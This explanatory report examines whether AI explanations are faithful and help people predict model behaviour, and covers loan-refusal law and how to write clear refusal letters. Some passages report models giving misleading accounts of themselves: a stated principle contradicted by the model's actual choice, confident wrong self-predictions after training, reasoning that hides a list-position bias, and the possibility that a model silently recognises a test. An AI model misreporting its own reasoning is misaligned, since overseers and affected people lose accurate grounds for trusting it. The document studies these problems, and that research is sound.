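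There is also no good theory yet of almost faithful explanations. Suzuki and Wang's theorem covers only complete faithfulness, and they leave anything less to future work. The bank wants to know how long an explanation has to be if it may be wrong about one real applicant in a hundred, but neither Suzuki and Wang nor Rao can give a figure for a real model.

Developers could test whether a short explanation can be true of a complex model by training several models of increasing complexity on the same records and explaining each in one sentence, one paragraph, one page and ten pages. They would use a fixed procedure to work out which decision each explanation implies for real applicants, then count how often it differs from the model's decision, separately for approved and refused applicants. If a page were nearly always enough, even for the most complex models, the theorems would matter little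 in practice. If errors stayed high among refused applicants, the bank would have to use a simpler model or limit its explanations to statements it could check.

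## Whether explanations help people predict what a model will do

A true explanation doesn't necessarily help anyone predict the model. To measure whether it does, researchers show an observer one input and the model's output, and ask what the model will do with another input. The observer answers first without the explanation and then with it. The difference is what the explanation was worth:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

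The first round matters because observers can often guess correctly without an explanation. Suppose an observer knows the refused applicant's three answers and the bank's decision, and has to predict the decision after each change to a single answer. Without an explanation, he assumes that the bank would still refuse her.

| What the observer hears | No stable income | No missed payment | Long history | Correct |
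|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | refuse | refuse | refuse | 1 of 3 |
| "We refused her because of her missed payment." | refuse | approve | refuse | 2 of 3 |
| "We refused her because of her missed payment and short history. Changing either would have been enough." | refuse | approve | approve | 3 of 3 |
| **What the bank would do** | refuse | approve | approve | |

Both explanations are fair, but the second is worth twice as much. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, also divide the gain by the room for improvement, since an observer who is already right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points:

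normalised gain = gain / (1 − accuracy without the explanation)

The first explanation scores 0.5 and the second scores 1. A negative score means that the explanation misled the observer.

### New inputs and edited inputs

In 2020, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal distinguished two versions of this test. In one, the observer predicts the model's output for a new input, such as a stranger's application. In the other, the observer sees the model's decision on one input, then predicts its decision on an edited version, as in the table above. An individual explanation should help mostly with edited inputs. Someone who has heard only why the bank refused this applicant knows little about how it treats people without a stable income, so a global explanation would help more with new inputs. Hase and Bansal tested several kinds of explanation on people and found clear benefits in only a few cases, including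 LIME on tabular data.

In 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to work with models that estimated apartment prices. People predicted the simple models' estimates more accurately, but they were no better at noticing when those estimates were wrong.

Chen and colleagues applied the test to language models in 2023 and found that models' explanations of their own answers did not consistently hold for edited questions. Their study also shows that good edits are hard to choose. In one case, a model explains its answer that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights, and the observer has to predict whether it will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. As Mayne and colleagues point out, the observer would need to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which was not needed to explain the first answer.

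### Confident students and hesitant models

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave the test to 28 students, using yes/no questions that require some background knowledge, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?". The students saw GPT-4's answer to one question and predicted its answer to a follow-up, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. Each time, they had to choose yes or no and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

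With the explanations, the students' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. The students always answered without the explanation first, so seeing the questions again may partly account for their higher confidence. The result should still worry developers, because people who are more confident but hardly more accurate will act on more wrong predictions.

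The students did worst on follow-ups that reversed an assumption. For example, GPT-4 said that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley, and explained that the two differ in shape, weight and purpose. The follow-up asked whether the Oscars could replace the pins if someone modified them to match. On questions like this, the students were right 36% of the time without explanations and 40% with them, both worse than a coin toss. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also settled the follow-up, but they could also mislead. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one student dropped a correct prediction and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

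Hong and Roth ran the same test with language models as observers, and the gains were much larger, about 31 points for GPT-3.5 and 15 for GPT-4.1. However, the models were allowed to say that they could not guess, and this counted as a wrong answer. Here is how GPT-3.5 did with GPT-4's chains of thought, on follow-ups that GPT-4 had written:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
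| Made a guess | 56.6% | 91.4% |
| Correct when it guessed | 84.3% | 88.2% |
| Correct overall | 47.6% | 80.7% |

The overall gain is 33 points, but the guesses GPT-3.5 made became only 4 points more accurate. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined to guess, it would have been right about 69% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, which halves the gain. The students could not decline to guess, so their 2-point gain isn't comparable with the models' 31-point gain.

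The model observers were also poor substitutes for the students. On the questions both answered, their predictions matched about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

### Explanations of predictions from records

The most favourable evidence comes from Harry Mayne and colleagues. Mayne had earlier found that language models are bad at naming the smallest change to an input that would reverse their answers. He and his colleagues then tested whether an observer could predict the effect of a change from the model's ordinary explanation.

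Researchers gave 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, short descriptions of patients, employees, bank customers and moral dilemmas. Each model made a yes/no prediction from each description, such as whether the patient has heart disease, and explained it. Five other models then predicted that model's answer for a second case. The researchers chose a second case from the same dataset that differed from the first in at most two features. Choosing from the dataset avoids impossible combinations of features, and changing two features at once can reveal whether an explanation captures how they interact.

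Across 7,000 pairs of cases, all 18 models' explanations helped the observers. The gain ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 points, or from 11% to 36.5% of the improvement needed to eliminate all their mistakes. Larger models gave better explanations in the Qwen 3 family of open models, but the commercial models showed no clear trend.

An explanation might help only because it contains sensible remarks about heart disease. To check this, the researchers also collected explanations from other models that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation helped more, even when the other model was stronger. The researchers take this as a sign of privileged access. But when Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on the same data about the first model, the second predicted the first as well as the first predicted itself.

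For between 5% and 15% of the explanations, all five observers made the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, and explained that because the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. Anyone who believed this explanation would have expected it to let the car continue again when the men and women were swapped, but it swerved into the men.

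The researchers compared how often explanations were badly misleading when a given feature changed and when it didn't. In the income task, changing a person's education made such failures about 1.4 times as likely, and changing occupation made them about 1.25 times as likely. Changing sex, race or age made no difference. Most failures therefore seem to come from difficulty describing how the model uses the relevant features rather than from an attempt to hide a bias, though the car example is an exception.

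### Gains that have little to do with the model

An explanation can also help an observer by making the task easier. Hong and Roth (2026) tested this in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* with 1,204 pairs of questions, each made up of a question and a different follow-up about the same Wikipedia passage. Three small open models answered the questions, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers. GPT-5 mini could read the passage in both rounds, and its prediction counted as correct only if it exactly matched the model's answer.

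| Explanation given to the observer | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The sentence that most influenced the answer | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The most influential word or short phrase | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| The most influential sentence and words together | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| The most influential evidence, rewritten as fluent prose | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The model's justification after answering | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The model's chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |

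Fluency did little to help people predict what the model would do. When a language model rewrote the selected evidence as a smoother sentence, most of the gain in prediction disappeared. Single words didn't help, probably because a word such as "founded" tells people little without its sentence.

Chains of thought helped most, but largely because they contained information about the passage rather than about the model. GPT-5 mini gained 24.0 points when it used Llama's chains of thought to predict Llama, and it still gained 18.2 on average when it used them to predict the other two models. So about three quarters of the benefit would have helped it predict any competent reader of the passage. In one example, GPT-5 mini had overlooked that the passage mentions an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. The chain of thought included this detail, and GPT-5 mini then correctly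 predicted that the model wouldn't give a founding date for the Eastern office.

Conversely, an observer can know the task so well that it doesn't need the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, in tests with new inputs. The observers, four language models with at most 15 billion parameters, had to predict the decisions of text classifiers, which decided, for example, whether a film review was positive or whether a biography described a surgeon or a dentist. In most versions of the test, the observers first saw 20 texts with the classifier's decisions, and in some of these versions they also saw explanations. They then predicted its decisions on 20 new texts.

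The researchers chose texts so that the classifier was wrong about half of them. An observer that ignored the classifier and always gave the correct label would therefore score about 50%. On one set of film reviews, observers without any examples or explanations did almost that, giving the correct label over 90% of the time and agreeing with the classifier only about half the time. Across all the tasks, the observers' predictions were 77% to 90% the same whichever examples and explanations they received. Telling them explicitly to imitate the classifier generally made their predictions worse.

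Explanations that listed concepts the classifier used worked best, typically raising accuracy by one to three points for three of the four observers. The fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, did worse with most explanations than with none. Poché and colleagues suspect that the observers mostly solved the task themselves, but acknowledge that small gains don't prove the observers ignored the explanations.

One remedy is to hide the names of the categories, so that the observer has to choose between "Class 0" and "Class 1" and can't rely on its own knowledge. But then an explanation can score well just by revealing the names. The researchers tried a fake explanation that only linked Class 0 to the word "surgeon", and it scored higher than every real method even though it contained nothing about how the classifier tells surgeons from other doctors. They recommend that every such test include a fake explanation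 like this, many of the model's errors, and tasks that the observer can't easily solve alone.

### CHIVE: finding the cause by editing the prompt

The studies so far used questions that researchers had prepared in advance. Karvonen and colleagues wanted to test explanations of the odd things models do in ordinary use, where nobody knows the cause beforehand. They built CHIVE, short for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits, which works in four steps:

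1. **Sample.** Run the model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collect 30 responses to each.
2. **Screen.** Have a second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, read the responses and pick out unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It also writes a yes/no question for recognising that behaviour.
3. **Investigate.** Have an AI agent suggest causes and test them. It edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and counts how often the behaviour still occurs. It runs about 10 to 15 such experiments.
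4. **Verify.** Have a judge model check whether the experiments support the agent's explanation, and discard the investigation if they don't.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script. The script contained a function that multiplied a random number by a parameter called "max", rounded down and added a parameter called "min". With the values 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually said 2 to 9. CHIVE tried various edits:

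| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% (26 of 30) |
| Rename the parameters "a" and "b" | 3% (1 of 30) |
| Rename them "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Add a comment saying what the parameters really do | 73% |
| Remove the rest of the script | 93% |

Gemma did the arithmetic correctly, but its answer relied on misleading parameter names such as "max", which sounds like an upper limit. The last row rules out the surrounding script as the cause. A developer could explain the error in one sentence: "The model relied more on the names of the parameters than on the calculation." A reader who understands that sentence can predict what will happen if someone renames the parameters.

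An investigation costs about $1.90 in AI model fees at the quality the researchers used for testing, or about 90 cents with fewer responses and checks. The researchers trust the measured effects of the edits, but don't treat the agent's explanations as the truth, since many are probably incomplete or partly wrong.

### Activation tools as explanations

The measured effects provide a good test of explanations. An observer reads the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimates the probability that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the answers clear, Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as effective only if it shifted the rate by at least 50 points, and as ineffective only if it shifted the rate by at most 15.

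They gave some observers access to one of three tools for reading Gemma's activations. Each observer could use its tool up to five times before answering. The scores below are the probability that an observer rates a randomly chosen effective edit above a randomly chosen ineffective one, so 0.5 is no better than chance:

| What the observer could use | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
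|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Plus an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Plus a natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Plus a sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped any of the observers, and two clearly worsened Gemini's performance. More tool calls didn't help, and neither did an overnight attempt by another model to find better instructions for using the tools.

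The tools revealed relevant information, but rarely how it was connected. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly identified the edited feature as the cause of the behaviour for only 3 of 479 effective edits. Otherwise, the observer had to infer a cause from hints, which could mislead. In one conversation, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default settings of an unrelated tool, and stopped using it when the researchers changed that setting. But the autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the observer concluded that Gemma had thought of a celebrity. An observer with only the conversation had noticed where the name came from.

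These tools have done better at finding secrets that researchers trained into models. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such a secret stands out in the activations because nothing in the conversation explains it, whereas the cause of an ordinary mistake is usually already in the prompt.

Karvonen and colleagues also question whether the tools are needed to think of possible causes. The developers of natural-language autoencoders had published four cases in which the tool suggested a cause for a model's behaviour, such as badly translated training data as the reason a model answered in the wrong language. Karvonen and colleagues described only the behaviour to two older Claude models, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, and asked for five possible causes. In all four cases, both models named the published cause among their first three guesses at least 60% of the time.

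### Better explanations for weak observers only

Karvonen and colleagues also trained two models to explain their own behaviour, using the explanations from CHIVE. They gave the models' own explanations to five observers, ranging from the small Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. Before training, these explanations helped none of the observers. After training, they helped the weakest observers but made the strongest ones' predictions worse.

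The trained models had learned to write confident, specific statements about which edits would change their behaviour, and many of these statements were wrong. They did little harm to weak observers' predictions, which were already poor, but they led strong observers, who could already predict well from the conversation, to abandon correct predictions. Similarly, an explanation that helps a new customer might mislead an experienced loan officer, so a developer who tests explanations only on novices could miss the harm.

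Chains of thought can mislead in the same way. In one prompt, researchers asked Qwen3-8B to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit. But the show was also first on the list. When the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses, a drop that a reader of the reasoning would not have expected.

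Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody needs to predict the effect of an edit if they can make the edit and run the model. They defend the exam as practice for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it had recognised a test without saying so. A tool that fails on questions with known answers deserves less trust on questions without them. The exam covers only behaviour with a clear cause in the prompt, and a perfect score may be impossible because some effects may not be predictable without running the model.

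The objection is often decisive for a bank that can run its own model. Explanations are more useful to people who don't have access to the model or don't know which changes to ask about.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of cases. Mayne and colleagues used records with a limited set of named features, so an explanation that cites a patient's age gives an observer definite information about a patient who differs only in age. CHIVE selects surprising behaviour, and the prompts are often long and messy. An explanation can be largely right about such a prompt without covering the particular edit made to it. Karvonen and colleagues suggest this as a reason why their results are less favourable. Loan decisions are closer to Mayne's records, so the more favourable results may carry over to them, although his observers were language models and not applicants.

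Explanations add little if the observer already predicts the model well, or if it ignores the model and solves the task itself. They can also raise scores without revealing anything about the model, as the Wikipedia passages did. A gain therefore means little unless it is compared with the gain from some other helpful text.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a single run is weak evidence about an explanation, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. Mayne and colleagues collected one answer per case, so an observer who correctly predicted what the model usually does could still be marked wrong. This probably made their gains look smaller than they were. CHIVE avoids the problem by collecting 30 responses.

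The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of human observers. Of the 2026 studies, only the one with 28 students tested people, and it was too small to detect a modest benefit. If people are right about 61% of the time without an explanation, a study comparing two separate groups needs roughly 1,450 predictions from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 5 percentage points, and about 9,200 to detect a gain of 2. Predictions by the same person tend to be similar, so a study that collects several from each person would need more.

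### An experiment that would decide

A better experiment would use several hundred people and a realistic loan model with perhaps 20 features. Everyone would see the same refused applications and predict the model's decisions on edited versions of them and on applications from strangers. The researchers would run each application many times if the model's answers vary, and include plenty of cases where the model does something a sensible person wouldn't expect. Each participant would give a probability instead of having the option to decline, and would be randomly assigned to one of four groups:

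- The first group sees only the decision.
- The second also reads the model's own explanation.
- The third reads an explanation by another model that reached the same decision.
- The fourth reads general advice about how banks judge applicants, of the same length.

If the second group predicted no better than the fourth, people would be learning about lending from the explanations, not about this model. If it did better than the fourth group but not the third, the explanations would be useful, but the bank could get equally useful ones from any capable model. If it did better than both, the model's own explanations would contain information about its behaviour that readers can use and can't get elsewhere. The researchers should also compare each group's stated probabilities with how often its predictions came true, because an explanation that makes people more certain without making them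 more accurate is worse than no explanation.

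## Whether developers can write explanations that lay readers understand

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a bad risk. She asked how the agency had reached that rating. It sent her a score and told her that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic facts about her. According to the judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, this information suggested that her credit was very good, which seems inconsistent with the refusal.

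In 2019, an Austrian court found that the agency had not explained the rating properly. The agency told the woman nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the decision, decided that the agency's earlier explanation was enough. She went to a second court, which asked the Court of Justice what a company in this position has to disclose.

### What the law demands

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 27 February 2025 that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets the person understand which of her data it used and how. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), handing over the algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm is not a concise and intelligible explanation. The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) adds that a detailed description of every step is not enough either.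 But it may be appropriate to tell the person how much different data would have changed the result, as a counterfactual does.

The ruling interprets the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The Court compared translations of "meaningful". The Dutch word means useful, the Romanian means relevant, and the English and German can mean both intelligible and valuable. The Court decided that these meanings complement each other, so an explanation has to be useful as well as clear.

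An expert appointed by the second Austrian court wanted the agency to disclose much more, including the mathematical formula, the value it gave the woman on each factor, and other scores from the six months before and after hers. A statistician could have used this information to check the agency's account, but few customers could. A company can't refuse to explain a decision just by calling its algorithm a trade secret. It has to show the secret material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. That seems sensible, because a clear explanation can be false, and someone with access to the model needs to be able to check it.

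The EU AI Act's *Article 86* adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that seriously affect someone and rely on certain high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but the rules for classifying and controlling these systems will not apply until 2 December 2027. The amending law that the European Union adopted in July 2026 did not change Article 86, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before the classification rules apply. The same law largely exempts systems already in use by 2 December 2027, unless their design changes significantly. For now, a refused borrower would do better to rely on the GDPR, as the Austrian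 woman did.

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific principal reasons. It can't just say that she fell short of its internal standards or qualifying score. Lenders generally give at most four reasons, often from a standard list that includes reasons such as card balances that are too high relative to the credit limits. The bank in the running example could comply by naming the missed payment and the short credit history. It would not have to add that fixing either one would have been enough, although that would be the most useful information for the applicant.

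In 2020 the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, wrote guidance with the Alan Turing Institute on how to explain algorithmic decisions. The guidance distinguishes six kinds of explanation, which cover the reasons for a decision, who is responsible for it, the data used, fairness, safety and performance, and the effects on people. Organisations choose which to put first according to the setting and the person affected. British government departments must also publish a transparency record for many of their algorithmic tools, with a short description for the public and a longer technical one. These records resemble model cards and don't explain individual decisions.

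Developers can learn from these rules what an explanation should achieve, but they have to work out for themselves how to write one.

### An eye-screening device and 194 developers

In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025) tested whether rules like these improve the explanations developers write. Their 194 participants were graduate students on a course in software engineering and machine learning. Most had some practical experience, and 29% had worked in industry as data scientists or software engineers.

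The students had to explain an imaginary low-cost device that screens people with diabetes for retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness. The device grades the disease from 0 (none) to 4 (severe), using a photograph of the eye and the patient's age and gender. Nurses or volunteers would use it in mobile clinics and patients' homes. The researchers supplied a trained neural network and the data, and asked the students to explain both how the device works overall, in a handbook for example, and how it reached one diagnosis, in a printed handout for example. The task took about eight hours. Before starting, the students had lectures, readings and a lab session on explanation methods, mostly technical ones such as LIME.

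In the first experiment, 124 students received a policy and assessed for themselves whether they had followed it. The short version was a single sentence asking for plain language, a clear description of the system, the name of whoever is responsible for it, and clear explanations of its results. The detailed version added a list of requirements, such as stating the device's limitations, the personal data it used and how to report harm. Text for untrained readers had to be at an eighth-grade reading level, which American pupils reach at 13 or 14. The researchers also varied the purpose that the policy gave for explaining the device, and assigned students to the six combinations at random:

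| Purpose given in the policy | Short policy | Detailed policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 students | 20 students |
| Effective collaboration between people and AI | 24 students | 17 students |
| Preserving people's dignity | 26 students | 20 students |

The policy's wording made hardly any difference to what students wrote. They tended to report the model's accuracy whether or not their policy asked for it, and they rarely named the organisation responsible, although every version of the policy asked for it in the first sentence. They seem to have written what they already understood. Almost all the explanations of a diagnosis (98%) included a picture of the eye with areas marked by a standard software tool, often with no advice on how to read it.

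In the second experiment, 70 students from the following semester all received the detailed policy, and this time their grade depended on following it. The researchers also told them to write the handbook for nurses or volunteers and the handout for patients. Compliance rose on almost every requirement, but only 20% of students reported the personal data used, and 47.1% gave a way to report misuse or harm. Some students encouraged readers to report problems without telling them whom to contact.

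Across both experiments, only four explanations of a diagnosis met the reading level, and no student met it in both documents. In the first experiment, many students claimed to have followed the policy when they obviously hadn't, though many of them admitted they had trouble with plain language. One objected that engineers should spend their time on "actual systems" rather than documentation.

### How the explanations failed

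The researchers also judged whether the explanations would make sense to nurses and patients, whatever the policy required. They found four common problems:

| Problem | How common | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Even an expert could not interpret it, or it was technically wrong | 7% of explanations of a diagnosis, 12% of global ones | A list of numbers for the top row of pixels in the photograph |
| The reader needed to know machine learning | 88% of all explanations | Terms such as "kappa" and "confusion matrix" |
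| The patient needed to know medicine | 22% of explanations of a diagnosis | "Neovascularization", with no definition |
| It ignored how the reader would use it | 66% of all explanations | No advice on what the patient should do next |

Most of the students could use the software, but they wrote for people like themselves. A marked picture of the eye can help a developer check whether the model is using the right area, but a patient is more likely to wonder whether she might go blind and which doctor to see. Some handbooks gave the model's accuracy for each age group without warning nurses to be careful with the groups for which it was less accurate.

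Grading led to a statistically significant reduction in only the last problem in the table, mainly in the handbooks. Nahar and colleagues think this is because students could not follow the policy on harms and reporting without considering something beyond the model. The students did little to simplify their language, even when they were graded.

A few students wrote suitable explanations. The better handbooks described errors in terms a nurse could use, such as how often the device misses the disease, and explained when to question its result. In one handout, the student listed the patient's details and diagnosis, then wrote, "Your eye scan shows proliferative diabetic retinopathy, a serious condition." The student went on to describe the abnormal blood vessels, warn that they could cause blindness and tell the patient to see an eye specialist urgently.

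The clinicians the researchers consulted would have liked even these explanations to contain less. Their own practice suggests a very short handout with the result, the personal data used, what to do next, and whom to call with questions or doubts. Nahar and colleagues also report that members of the public, when asked, tend not to want technical detail and would rather know that a model was involved, what data it used, and whether outsiders had audited it.

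The study's main weakness is that no nurse or patient judged the explanations. Two raters agreed almost perfectly on a sample of 40, but both could have been too strict, and the researchers acknowledge that they may be more critical than typical users. The students also had no access to doctors or patients, whereas a team in a company might. The second experiment both told students who their readers were and graded them, so it can't separate the effects of the two changes. Still, naming the reader and threatening a lower grade together did not produce many readable explanations, so a company shouldn't expect a written policy to produce many either.

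### What working engineers report

Interviews with practitioners suggest that similar problems occur outside the classroom. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people who work on explaining language models, most of them in industry. The interviewees wanted explanations to be faithful and simple, but 73% were dissatisfied with the methods they had. They found it particularly hard to judge whether an explanation was good, and disagreed about what "explainability" means.

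In *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 engineers, data scientists and product staff at nine news organisations about the software that recommends articles. Daily operations usually took priority over explaining recommendations, even where the organisation personalised them. Some teams had useful charts for discussing the software with their own newsrooms. An explanation for colleagues may be easier to write than one for readers, since colleagues can ask what it means.

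Kareem and colleagues also describe earlier interviews with 22 people at the BBC, whose official principles on AI include transparency and explainability. BBC teams interpreted these principles in different ways, much as the students did with their policy. In other studies that Kareem and colleagues cite, engineers used explanation tools mostly for debugging, and even data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them.

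All these samples are small. People who agree to talk about explanations probably care about them more than most engineers do, so it is more worrying that so many were dissatisfied or had other priorities.

### A procedure for writing an explanation

Nahar and colleagues recommend giving developers concrete techniques, such as interviewing users and revising drafts. Combined with the legal duties, their advice suggests this procedure:

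1. Name one reader and the decision she faces. A refused applicant has to decide whether to dispute the refusal, wait and apply again, or try another bank. A loan officer has to decide whether to overrule the model, and needs a different text.
2. State the result and the facts about her that the model used, with enough detail for her to spot a mistake. "A missed payment in March 2025" is better than "your payment record".
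3. Tell her what would have changed the result. Run the model on each change before mentioning it.
4. Tell her how sure the system is, including what nobody knows.
5. Explain how to object, whom to contact and what that person can do. The legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale have argued that people harmed by an algorithm want action more than an explanation.
6. Have several readers restate the text in their own words and predict the decision in a new case. Rewrite whatever they get wrong.

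The first step determines what to leave out. A fact can be true, interesting and easy to understand but irrelevant to the reader's decision, as was most of what the students wrote about how they trained and tested the model.

Developers could ask a language model for a first round of criticism or have it play the reader. Nahar and colleagues suggest both. When they used a language model to check their own coding of the students' work, it helped them find and correct 92 of 868 labels, but it was unreliable for another part of the analysis. A language model can also process terms like "confusion matrix", so it may not flag them as unclear to a patient.

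Nobody has shown that this procedure works as a whole. The experiment with students shows that developers need more than a policy, but it didn't test these remedies.

### What a readability formula measures

To check the reading level, Nahar and colleagues used the Flesch-Kincaid formula:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

The result corresponds to a year of American schooling. Longer sentences and longer words both raise it. A text with 15 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word scores about 8, so it would just meet the policy's requirement.

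The Flesch-Kincaid formula is easy to apply, and it catches the long sentences and abstract nouns that fill many official letters. But it only counts words, sentences and syllables, so it can't tell whether readers will understand a text. "The kappa is low. The loss is high." gets a grade of −0.8, below the first year of school, although hardly any patients would understand either sentence. A letter's grade can also stay the same if its words are shuffled or it gives the wrong reason for a refusal.

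It can also give good writing a high grade. The passage from the student's handout about the patient's retinopathy scores about grade 11, partly because "proliferative diabetic retinopathy" has 14 syllables. Yet the researchers picked the passage as an example of clear language, and a patient needs the name of her disease to talk to a specialist. A developer should reread a text that gets a high grade, but the grade doesn't prove that the text is unclear.

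### The refusal letter, badly and well

The refused applicant has a stable income and a missed payment but no long credit history. Suppose the bank counts five years as long, and she has had credit for two. A developer who relied on the output of standard tools might send her this:

> An automated classification model evaluated your application. The model output of 40 did not meet the decision threshold of 60. Feature attributions relative to the baseline were +20 for income stability, −30 for payment delinquency and 0 for credit history duration. The model achieves 94% precision on held-out data. This decision reflects our internal lending criteria.

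Every figure in this letter is correct. But the zero hides the fact that a longer credit history would have got her the loan, and the 94% is only the share of approved borrowers in the bank's test who repaid. The last sentence gives no specific reason, and she doesn't know how to object.

Here is a letter that follows the procedure:

> We have decided not to give you a loan. A computer program made this decision from three facts about you: you have a stable income, you missed a payment in March 2025, and you have had credit for two years. After a missed payment, we lend only to people who have a stable income and at least five years of credit. You would have got the loan if you had not missed the payment, or if you had had credit for five years. You can apply again once you have five years of credit, but you will still need a stable income, and our rules may change. We cannot be sure that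 you would have failed to pay us back. We never find out how many of the people we refuse would have paid. If a fact is wrong, or if you want a person to look at your case, you can call the number above. A loan officer will check the facts and can change the decision.

This letter is about three times as long as the bad first letter but much easier to read. Its reading level is about grade 4, compared with about grade 12 for the first. Sentences in both average 11 or 12 words, so the difference comes entirely from its shorter words.

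A bank whose model used hundreds of features would probably have to leave out the rule about missed payments and list only the most important facts, but it could keep the rest of the letter.

### Trying the letter on readers

The bank should give the letter to people who resemble its applicants and had no part in writing it. These readers first put the letter into their own words. One of them might think that "five years of credit" means five years with a bank account, a misunderstanding that no readability formula would detect. If one reader in five would make a particular mistake, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five readers will make it, and an 89% chance with ten.

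Then they predict what the bank would do with other applicants:

| New applicant | The bank's decision | What the good letter supports |
|---|---|---|
| Stable income, missed payment, six years of credit | approve | approve |
| No stable income, missed payment, six years of credit | refuse | refuse |
| No stable income, no missed payment, six years of credit | refuse | The letter doesn't cover this case |

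People who read only the bad letter would probably get the first case wrong, because they would think credit history doesn't count. The third case checks for overconfidence, so the test must let readers answer "I can't tell." If many of them are sure the bank would approve this applicant, they have mistaken the rule about missed payments for the whole policy. The bank could fix that by adding "We never lend to people without a stable income." It should then test the new version on different people, since the first group already know what the letter is meant to say.
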